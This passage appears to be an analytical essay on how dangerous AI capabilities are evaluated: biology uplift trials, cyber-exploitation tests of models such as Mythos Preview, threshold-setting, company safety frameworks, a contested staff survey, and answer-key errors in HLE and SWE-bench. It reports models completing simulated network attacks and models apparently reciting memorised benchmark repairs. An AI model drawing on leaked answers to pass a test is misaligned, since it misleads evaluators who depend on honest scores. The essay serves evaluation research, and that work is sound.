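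Both the internet group and the AI group named YouTube as their most useful resource, and a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in writing. The AI group also didn't make full use of AI, since 40 percent never uploaded an image for it to examine.

AISI reports that in its unpublished studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more did better. Without figures for a comparison group, these results don't show how much the AI helped. Persistent people may both ask the AI more questions and succeed more often. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells.

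### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Evaluators can test hacking ability more directly, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, but the choice of task still matters. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to selected organisations. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack.

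Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two abilities separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks using a version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had earlier judged the two models equal, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks they used and partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview.

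Models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the search. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much would produce the May increase without a better model.

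Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which had already been heavily checked, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But those tools had already searched the code, and nobody knows how many flaws were left. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its gain in finding them was uncertain, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. An evaluator who tested only exploitation would therefore have reported a much larger gain than one who tested only curl.

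AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows the same problem within exploitation. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, a moderate lead. The difference looks larger if only complete attacks count, because Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and no earlier model had done so. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

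### Do evaluators choose tasks to alarm or to reassure?

Some critics say evaluators choose tasks that make models look dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policy makers not to rely on assessments that lack "theoretical validity or methodological rigor". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and wanted to know the test conditions.

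Written questions and undefended networks are cheap and safe to use, which can explain their popularity without assuming that evaluators want to alarm people, even though the questions suit language models and the networks suit attackers. The trials are stronger evidence against the complaint. Zhang and colleagues published the long task on which AI didn't help, and Hong and colleagues expected a large effect and reported that they hadn't found one. The exaggeration comes more from how people worded the results than from which tasks they chose. Zhang and colleagues themselves presented an odds ratio as a gain in accuracy, and Chow's headline described a written test as laboratory work.

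The opposite complaint is that evaluators choose tasks that let models pass as safe. Ho and Berg point out that companies have a reason to test too little, since finding danger brings extra safeguards and delay. Four of the eight companies they examined had published nothing about whether they had run biological tests.

Small trials are the clearest way to pass a model unintentionally. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic with the finding "No evidence of uplift". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. With five people in each group, even four successes with AI and one without would not be statistically significant. A trial this small can help researchers plan a larger one, but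 a null result doesn't show that the model provides no uplift.

A trial can also understate the danger if its tasks are harder than those an attacker would face. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the trial by Hong and colleagues understates the danger by setting harder tasks. Its eight-week limit has the same effect, since a determined attacker might persist for longer. Two other features overstate the danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers would have to find or build, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

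Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 suggests that companies don't always choose a lenient reading. One of its stated thresholds for a planning trial was five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25 percent, so the threshold was 125 percent, which would be unreachable if scores were capped at 100. Ho and Berg couldn't tell from Anthropic's account whether there was such a cap. Anthropic still applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the risk.

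### What a proxy must show

The evaluator first has to say which step of which threat the task represents. Success at growing cells, for example, is evidence about that skill, not about obtaining materials or avoiding detection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many thresholds for hacking ability rest only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with weak links to evidence.

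The task must also leave room for AI to make a difference. If almost everyone in the comparison group fails, as in the laboratory trial, even a large relative gain is hard to detect. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that if almost everyone in that group succeeds, AI isn't what makes the task possible. Such a result would still be worrying for other reasons.

A score is evidence only to the extent that dangerous and harmless models would score differently. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it would double a novice's odds of success. In this table, the figures for the knowledge test are invented, while those for the laboratory trial use the 36 percent chance of detection from Hong and colleagues and the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate.

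| Result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | New estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well on the knowledge test | 99% | 80% | 24% |
| Does badly on the knowledge test | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Trial finds a significant effect | 36% | 5% | 64% |
| Trial finds no significant effect | 64% | 95% | 14% |

A low score on the knowledge test almost rules out the dangerous capability, while a high score barely changes the estimate of whether a model has it. An easy test is therefore useful as a rule-out evaluation, which is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as long as some models still fail it. A small, demanding trial can raise serious concern if it finds an effect, but finding none doesn't rule much out.

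Whether an evaluation can rule out a dangerous capability also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance. AISI stopped its simulated attacks at a fixed computing budget, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly suspecting a safe one, so the standard for clearing a model should be higher.

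Lastly, scores on the stand-in test should predict results on the realistic one. SecureBio calls measures that do this "correlates of uplift", after the blood tests that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high VCT scores, but the models had a small or uncertain effect in the laboratory. One case can't show whether models with higher scores help people more, so researchers would have to repeat the same laboratory tasks with stronger models and check whether gains on the two tests rise together.

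## Setting the threshold for a dangerous capability

Someone has to decide what score on a proxy task indicates a dangerous capability. School systems and licensing boards make the same kind of decision when they set a pass mark, and they have argued for decades about how to do it.

### Pass marks and the borderline candidate

William Angoff, a psychologist at ETS, described the best-known method for setting a pass mark in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The judge then adds up the estimates, so chances of 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent on four questions give an expected score of 2.4. The pass mark is the average of the judges' totals.

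Suppose three judges rate a 50-question test this way and arrive at 37, 40 and 43. The pass mark is 40, or 80 percent. Three other judges could easily have settled on 38 or 42, so the pass mark has a margin of error in addition to any error in the candidates' scores.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government program, tests samples of pupils across the country to show how well schools are doing. In the early 1990s its governing board used versions of Angoff's method to divide the results into three achievement levels: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Three evaluators hired by the board advised against using the first set of levels, and the board ended their contract. In 1993 a National Academy of Education panel called the procedure "fundamentally flawed". It found that judges expected too little of borderline pupils on easy questions and too much on hard ones,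 and that they set different standards for multiple-choice and written answers. A judge with a clear picture of a borderline pupil should reach roughly the same standard whichever questions they rate.

Defenders replied that every standard is a judgement, that licensing boards had relied on the method for years, and that no true cut-off exists for the judges to miss. The last point is right, but it doesn't answer the panel's finding, because judges whose standard shifts with the question format aren't applying any one definition of "proficient".

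The names of the levels also confused readers, many of whom took "Proficient" to mean working at grade level when the board meant solid command of challenging material. In 1996 only about 29 percent of fourth-graders reached it in science, although an international study had just placed American fourth-graders near the top of 26 countries. Congress required the levels to keep a trial label until an official evaluation found them reasonable, valid and informative to the public, and they still had the label decades later.

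### Which mistake is worse

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that deciding whether evidence is strong enough requires considering what happens if the decision is wrong. A factory needs much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

It can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and F the cost of putting those safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

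p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worth having once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 10 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. In the worked example about laboratory trials, a trial that found no significant effect still left a 14 percent chance that the model was dangerous. That exceeds both thresholds, so the developer should add the safeguards.

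The developer bears most of F, through delay and lost sales, while other people would suffer most of M. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the threshold, and a developer that weighs mainly its own losses will set it too high.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that scientists have to choose which error to risk before they have a probability to report. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin counted different numbers of cancers. Each had to decide whether to call a doubtful growth malignant, and wrongly calling it malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous. AI evaluators face similar choices when they mark a half-correct laboratory plan.

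Douglas later argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not count as evidence themselves. An evaluator can demand very strong evidence before clearing a model, because a mistake could kill people. But the evaluator can't raise the model's score for that reason, or lower it because the launch is next week.

### The same score under two burdens of proof

A model answers 36 of 50 questions correctly, or 72 percent, and the threshold is 80. If the questions are a random sample of the task population, the usual approximate 95 percent interval is

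0.72 ± 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50)

which runs from about 60 to 84 percent. The score is below the line, but the interval includes it. A model whose true success rate was exactly 80 percent would do this badly about one time in nine.

The right conclusion depends on whether the model must be proven dangerous or proven safe. The evaluator could call the model dangerous only if the whole interval lies above 80, or clear it only if the whole interval lies below 80.

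| Right answers out of 50 | If danger needs proof | If safety needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| 33 or fewer (up to 66%) | Treat as safe | Treat as safe |
| 34 to 44 (68 to 88%) | Treat as safe | Treat as dangerous |
| 45 or more (from 90%) | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous |

For 11 of the 51 possible scores, about a fifth of the scale, the verdict depends on the burden of proof rather than on the model's answers. People are also most likely to disagree about these scores. Adding questions narrows this range. With about 125 questions, the whole interval for a score of 72 percent would fall below 80 percent.

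The number of attempts also affects whether a model reaches the threshold. If a model had a 72 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it would have about a 13 percent chance of scoring at least 80 percent on a single run, but about an even chance on the best of five. Taking the best run is a sensible precaution when missing a dangerous capability could cause serious harm. But if the threshold was chosen for single runs, applying it to the best of five makes the safety test much stricter.

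Some developers use more than one threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a long test of virology tasks in which a score below 50 percent rules the concern out, a score above 80 percent rules it in, and a score in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on one of the two tasks, counting the best of five attempts, and Anthropic treated this as reaching the upper threshold.

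### OpenAI's biology study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early study of whether AI could help with biological weapons, shows how much can depend on a statistical convention. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level each completed five written tasks covering the stages from idea to release. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Graders who didn't know who had used AI marked the answers.

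GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI had applied a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant 92 percent of the time. Correcting for all 50 lowers the cut-off to 0.001. With 25 people on each side, the true difference would then have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, instead of about 0.7, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. OpenAI added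 in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that the real result was in the footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study was designed to test whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought the error was probably innocent but hid a worrying result.

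His main objection is strong. OpenAI wrote that a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but increases misses. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as the main outcome before the study began, that single planned test would have needed no correction, but nobody can now show that OpenAI would have chosen accuracy.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks when OpenAI counted how many scored at least 8 out of 10, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include a few better biologists could lead on every one. He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five people would have succeeded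 with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

Marcus called the threshold of 8 arbitrary, and OpenAI came close to agreeing. It tried other thresholds, found similar results at 7, and wrote that more research was needed on how much extra access to information would be dangerous. So even if the gain of 0.88 points had been statistically significant, it wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous. The study was also too small for the lack of significance to support the words "at most". Walsh (2024) also thought the conclusion might overstate the results.

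### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies now publish frameworks that describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds for hacking in January 2026, and the first four rows below are shortened versions of their entries. The last two rows give Anthropic's wording after its revisions of April and May 2026.

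| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", hacking | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical", hacking | Without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
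| Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift Level 1" | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Magic, "Critical", hacking (one of several conditions) | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
| Anthropic, AI research | Double the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| Anthropic, "CB-2" | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a new biological or chemical weapon from start to finish |

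Two of these contain a number, and none of them names a test score. Somebody inside the company has to translate the sentence into a test and a cut-off, much as NAEP's judges had to turn the word "proficient" into a number of right answers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with nothing measurable behind them. (Those grades are themselves a weighted total of 65 criteria, and they came before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026.)

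One argument for vague wording is that a developer that fixed a score in advance would be stuck with it even if the test turned out to be poor. Google DeepMind has responded to this problem by adding a lower "alert threshold", which is meant to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches the actual threshold. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the actual one.

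Anthropic has changed its wording several times. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. For a time, the threshold for AI research was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. A rewrite in February 2026 based the threshold on a doubling of the rate of progress, and in April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The two differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still wait just as long for computing power.

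In May Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, which had been about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources and is now about replacing the world's leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company called the change a clarification. But replacing those specialists sounds harder than helping a competent team, so the new threshold may well be higher. The next month Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 didn't cross it, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Judging the model under the old wording as well would have shown whether the change affected the result.

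### Crossing a threshold by forecast

A company can also declare that a model has reached a threshold because it expects the model to reach it. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of the o3 model to qualify as "High" for biology. The next month, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent that classification as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

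Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

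Zinner points out that the system card and the prospectus can both be true, since the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. The company may also have judged the risk differently because the documents have different readers. Investors can sue a company that leaves a risk out of a prospectus, while a system card accompanies a product that the company wants people to use.

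Here the verdict is explicitly based on the expected answer, which is fine as long as everyone can see that. Waiting until a model has plainly doubled the pace of AI progress would leave little time to respond. But nobody should later cite the announcement as a measurement that confirms the forecast.

### When the tests run out

Rule-out evaluations stop being useful once models pass them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed several of Anthropic's in February 2026, when the threshold was still the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

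| Test for AI research ability | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks modelled on the company's own | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up a small training program | 4 times | 34 times |
| Speeding up low-level code, standard set-up | 100 times | 190 times (best run) |
| The same, experimental set-up | 100 times | 427 times (best run) |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

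The two rows on low-level code come from the same model with different supporting software. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work. Whether Opus 4.6 could do a week's work on this task therefore depended on the supporting software, and a confidence interval doesn't cover that uncertainty.

Anthropic didn't claim that these results made Opus 4.6 a replacement for a researcher. It based its verdict mainly on a survey of its own staff and said it would probably discontinue most of these automated tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded with "Yikes". He agreed with releasing the model under the existing safeguards but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, and said other companies' systems were worse.

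### Sixteen colleagues

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could, with three months of improvements to its tools, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. The company then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible", and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it.

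Anthropic said it went back to the five respondents because several of them had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for instance by doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. It wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Yet in the same document it mentioned that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough tools.

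The evaluator METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that one of the five people who had first given alarming answers never directly said that the model fell short. That left fifteen people on the reassuring side and one with no clear answer. METR (2026) said Anthropic's count turned a missing response into a negative one. The follow-up still reduced the number of alarming answers from five to none, and four of the five people changed their answers.

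METR also criticised the survey's design. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent and someone who put it at zero ticked the same box. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see which answer the company expected. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form, but it found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

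Rechecking only one kind of answer biases a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model meets the threshold, and one in five people on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. At first, 32 say the model meets it, including 16 who mean it and 16 who misread. Rechecking only those 32 lowers the count to 16, while rechecking everyone would give the true figure of 20. Terman's team checked IQs against teachers' ratings in the same one-sided way.

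In this example, though, the one-sided check corrects a larger error than it leaves uncorrected, because misreading could well explain most of Anthropic's five alarming answers. The company could have removed the doubt by asking all 16 respondents a clearer question.

It is hard to say how much the change mattered, because Anthropic had set no cut-off beforehand. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of work. Five positive answers out of 16 might not have met that standard anyway. Zero wouldn't have been very reassuring either, because if the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff, about one employee in five could still have held the alarming view.

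The verdict mattered less than the argument about it suggests. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to apply a certain standard of security, which was already in place, and to argue in writing that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals was acceptable. Anthropic wrote such a report anyway, because its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It considered Anthropic's published evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation.

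### Earlier models as the baseline

When a fixed threshold is hard to defend, evaluators can instead compare a new model with the previous one, as Anthropic has done in part. It noted that none of the 16 employees thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the one before it. In June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5's ability in AI research as well below that of its engineers and "on the expected trendline of improvement". Being on trend shows that the latest improvement wasn't unusual, but models that keep improving steadily will still eventually reach the threshold.

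Suppose a developer flags a model only when it beats its predecessor by more than 10 points. Four releases that each gain 8 points would take the score from 40 to 72 without a flag, while a fixed threshold of 60 would flag the third release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called this a "frog-boiling effect" and gave it as the reason for not treating one biology test as strong evidence of safety. Scores on that test had risen from 49 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 percent with Opus 4.5 and 60 percent with Opus 4.6. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14 percent on a sample of the questions.

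Comparisons between models also require the same conditions. In a trial where experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 critical errors on average, while an earlier group using Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6. The newer model may look less helpful only because its users had less time.

Anthropic lowered the threshold for this trial from 4.5 errors to 1.8 after consulting experts. The result was far from either figure, so the change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6. It could affect the verdict on a later model, because users who averaged three errors would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

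Other companies' models can also serve as the baseline. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, is a reasonable measure for a decision about a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if a rival already offers the same help. OpenAI's April 2025 framework accordingly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

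This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. If two companies each promise never to add more than 2 points to the risk from the other's best model, ten alternating releases can raise the risk from 10 points to 30 without either company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

The trials that compare AI with the internet have a similar problem. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its internet-only group who used AI, including the AI built into search engines. An evaluator who allowed AI tools today would probably measure a smaller benefit from a new model, because the comparison group would already have much of that benefit. The smaller figure would suit a company deciding whether to release the model, but a government that wants to know how many people could now make a weapon needs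 the comparison without any AI.

A developer can publish both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add given other developers' models. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers both, which Zvi notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

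## Correcting and revising a test after seeing results

After setting the threshold and running the test, an evaluator may think the result looks wrong, perhaps because a strong model failed questions it should find easy. The evaluator then looks for faults in the test and often finds some, because most large tests have them. If the result had looked right, the evaluator would probably not have checked. The final score can therefore be biased towards what the evaluator expected, even if every correction is sound.

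It often makes sense to check surprising results more carefully. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees Celsius on a snowy day is probably broken. This becomes a problem when the surprise concerns what the test is supposed to find out. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called this the experimenter's regress. His best-known example is the search for gravitational waves, which Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that he had detected. Other physicists built detectors and mostly found nothing. To know whether a detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector.

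The regress stops when people have some other way to tell whether the instrument works. Collins gave the example of a laser, which either burns through the target or doesn't. AI evaluators often have another way to check too, since an expert can derive an answer again and a program can test whether a puzzle has a solution, though someone still has to decide which answers to check.

### Checking only the failures

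A grader marks a model right on 70 of 100 questions. The answer key is wrong on ten of the 100. On six of those ten, the model gave the correct answer and was marked wrong, and on the other four it gave the same wrong answer as the key and was marked right.

| What the evaluator checks | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 70 |
| Failures only | +6 | 76 |
| Passes only | −4 | 66 |
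| Everything | +6 − 4 | 72 |

An evaluator who expects the model to be strong will check the failures, and one who distrusts it will check the passes. Their scores end up ten points apart, even though neither made a false correction. Dropping the faulty questions instead of repairing them has the same problem to a lesser degree. The score is 74.5 percent (70 out of 94) after checking only the failures and 73.3 percent (66 out of 90) after checking every question.

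There is a good reason to start with the failures, though. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong, a wrong key always costs the model the mark, and the model's true accuracy is a. Then

share of failures caused by the key = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 10 percent of a test's answer keys are wrong, they cause about 18 percent of the failures of a model that is right half the time, but 69 percent for one that is right 95 percent of the time. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) similarly reports that in image recognition, 42 to 48 percent of errors among the five most accurate of 103 models were on images with a wrong or doubtful label.

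Leaving passed questions unreviewed matters more when a model can easily match a wrong answer key. A model can do this by luck on a multiple-choice question, but when the answer is a long number, it almost has to make the same mistake as the question writer or have seen the answer before. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a likely case of prior exposure among reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys he had detected, while its peers agreed with 38 percent.

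### Physics answers that the experts got wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and gave them to five AI agents. They first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several problems. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

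The main text doesn't describe a similar check of the answers that agreed with the experts' from the start. This probably matters little here, because the answers are numbers that nobody could guess. It could matter for problems adapted from a published paper, because the expert and the agent might both have relied on the same faulty formula.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the surprising observation that physicists were finding the models very capable even though the models scored badly on physics benchmarks. The team had experts examine six of these benchmarks. On four of them, the experts looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam had 98 such questions out of 202. The experts attributed 86 of these failures to the question or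 its answer key, four to the grader and eight to the model. After the team dropped the 86 questions, Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

All of that rise comes from the smaller number of questions. Sol's original score equals about 95 right answers out of 202, and its corrected score about 91 out of 116. If the 86 missing questions had correct keys, Sol could score anywhere from 45 percent on the full set, if it got them all wrong, to 88 percent, if it got them all right. Ansari and colleagues say that Sol often had the right answer when the key was wrong, so its score would probably be towards the upper end of that range.

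Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, is better evidence. The experts examined every question, regardless of how the model had answered, and repaired 29 while dropping only one. Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Seeing the model's answers may have swayed the experts, but it is hard to attribute a 26-point rise to that.

The regress is harder to escape on CritPt because the benchmark's answer keys are secret. Artificial Analysis gave Sol 32.3 percent on its 70 problems. The experts worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and by those answers Sol scored 82.6 percent before anyone had changed a question. Even if Sol had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent overall, so either the keys or the grading must differ greatly. Outsiders can't settle which is at fault while the official keys stay secret. Astra's near-perfect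 score on fresh problems of a similar kind suggests that the experts were closer to the truth.

### The chemistry and biology of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and noticed strange answers in the exam's key. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, give or take 3.7 points.

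The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, so they could easily miss the wrong answer keys that Phan and colleagues' screen tended to let through.

The benchmark's makers ran their own check and revised their paper. They estimated an error rate of 18 percent on a health-focused subset, or 25 percent if they relied on a single expert reviewer. Much of their disagreement with FutureHouse was therefore about how many experts must reject an answer before it counts as wrong. FutureHouse had a commercial interest in attributing its agents' failures to errors in the benchmark, but its estimate isn't one-sided because it covers all questions of this type, not just the ones its agents missed.

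If 18 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 82 percent. A score well above that would be a bad sign, because the model would have to be reproducing the question writers' mistakes.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source programs by running hidden tests on the repaired code. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of these, about twice its score on the original benchmark. OpenAI reported that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the increase didn't come only from clearer tasks being easier.

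Some later scores covered only part of the set. OpenAI left out 23 tasks that it couldn't run on its own computers. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6 percent without those tasks and 52.1 percent with them counted as failures. That August it reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5 on the remaining 477 tasks. Depending on the missing 23, GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been between 71.5 and 76.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5 percent on all 500, so it was unclear which model was ahead.

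By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which made OpenAI suspect the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them (about 82). One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

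This review covered only tasks that a model had struggled with, so on its own it would suggest that scores were too low. But OpenAI also found reason to doubt some passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. These made up 6.2 percent of the test, about as much as the best score had gained in those six months. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. OpenAI then probed three companies' models on every task, and all of them could recite details of some repairs or task descriptions.

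Tests can also pass incorrect answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) notes that UTBoost, a tool that adds tests, exposed incorrect repairs that SWE-bench had accepted. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. That was more defensible than raising every model's score by the number of bad tasks, because the faults included accepting incorrect repairs as well as rejecting correct ones.

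### Puzzles that had no solution

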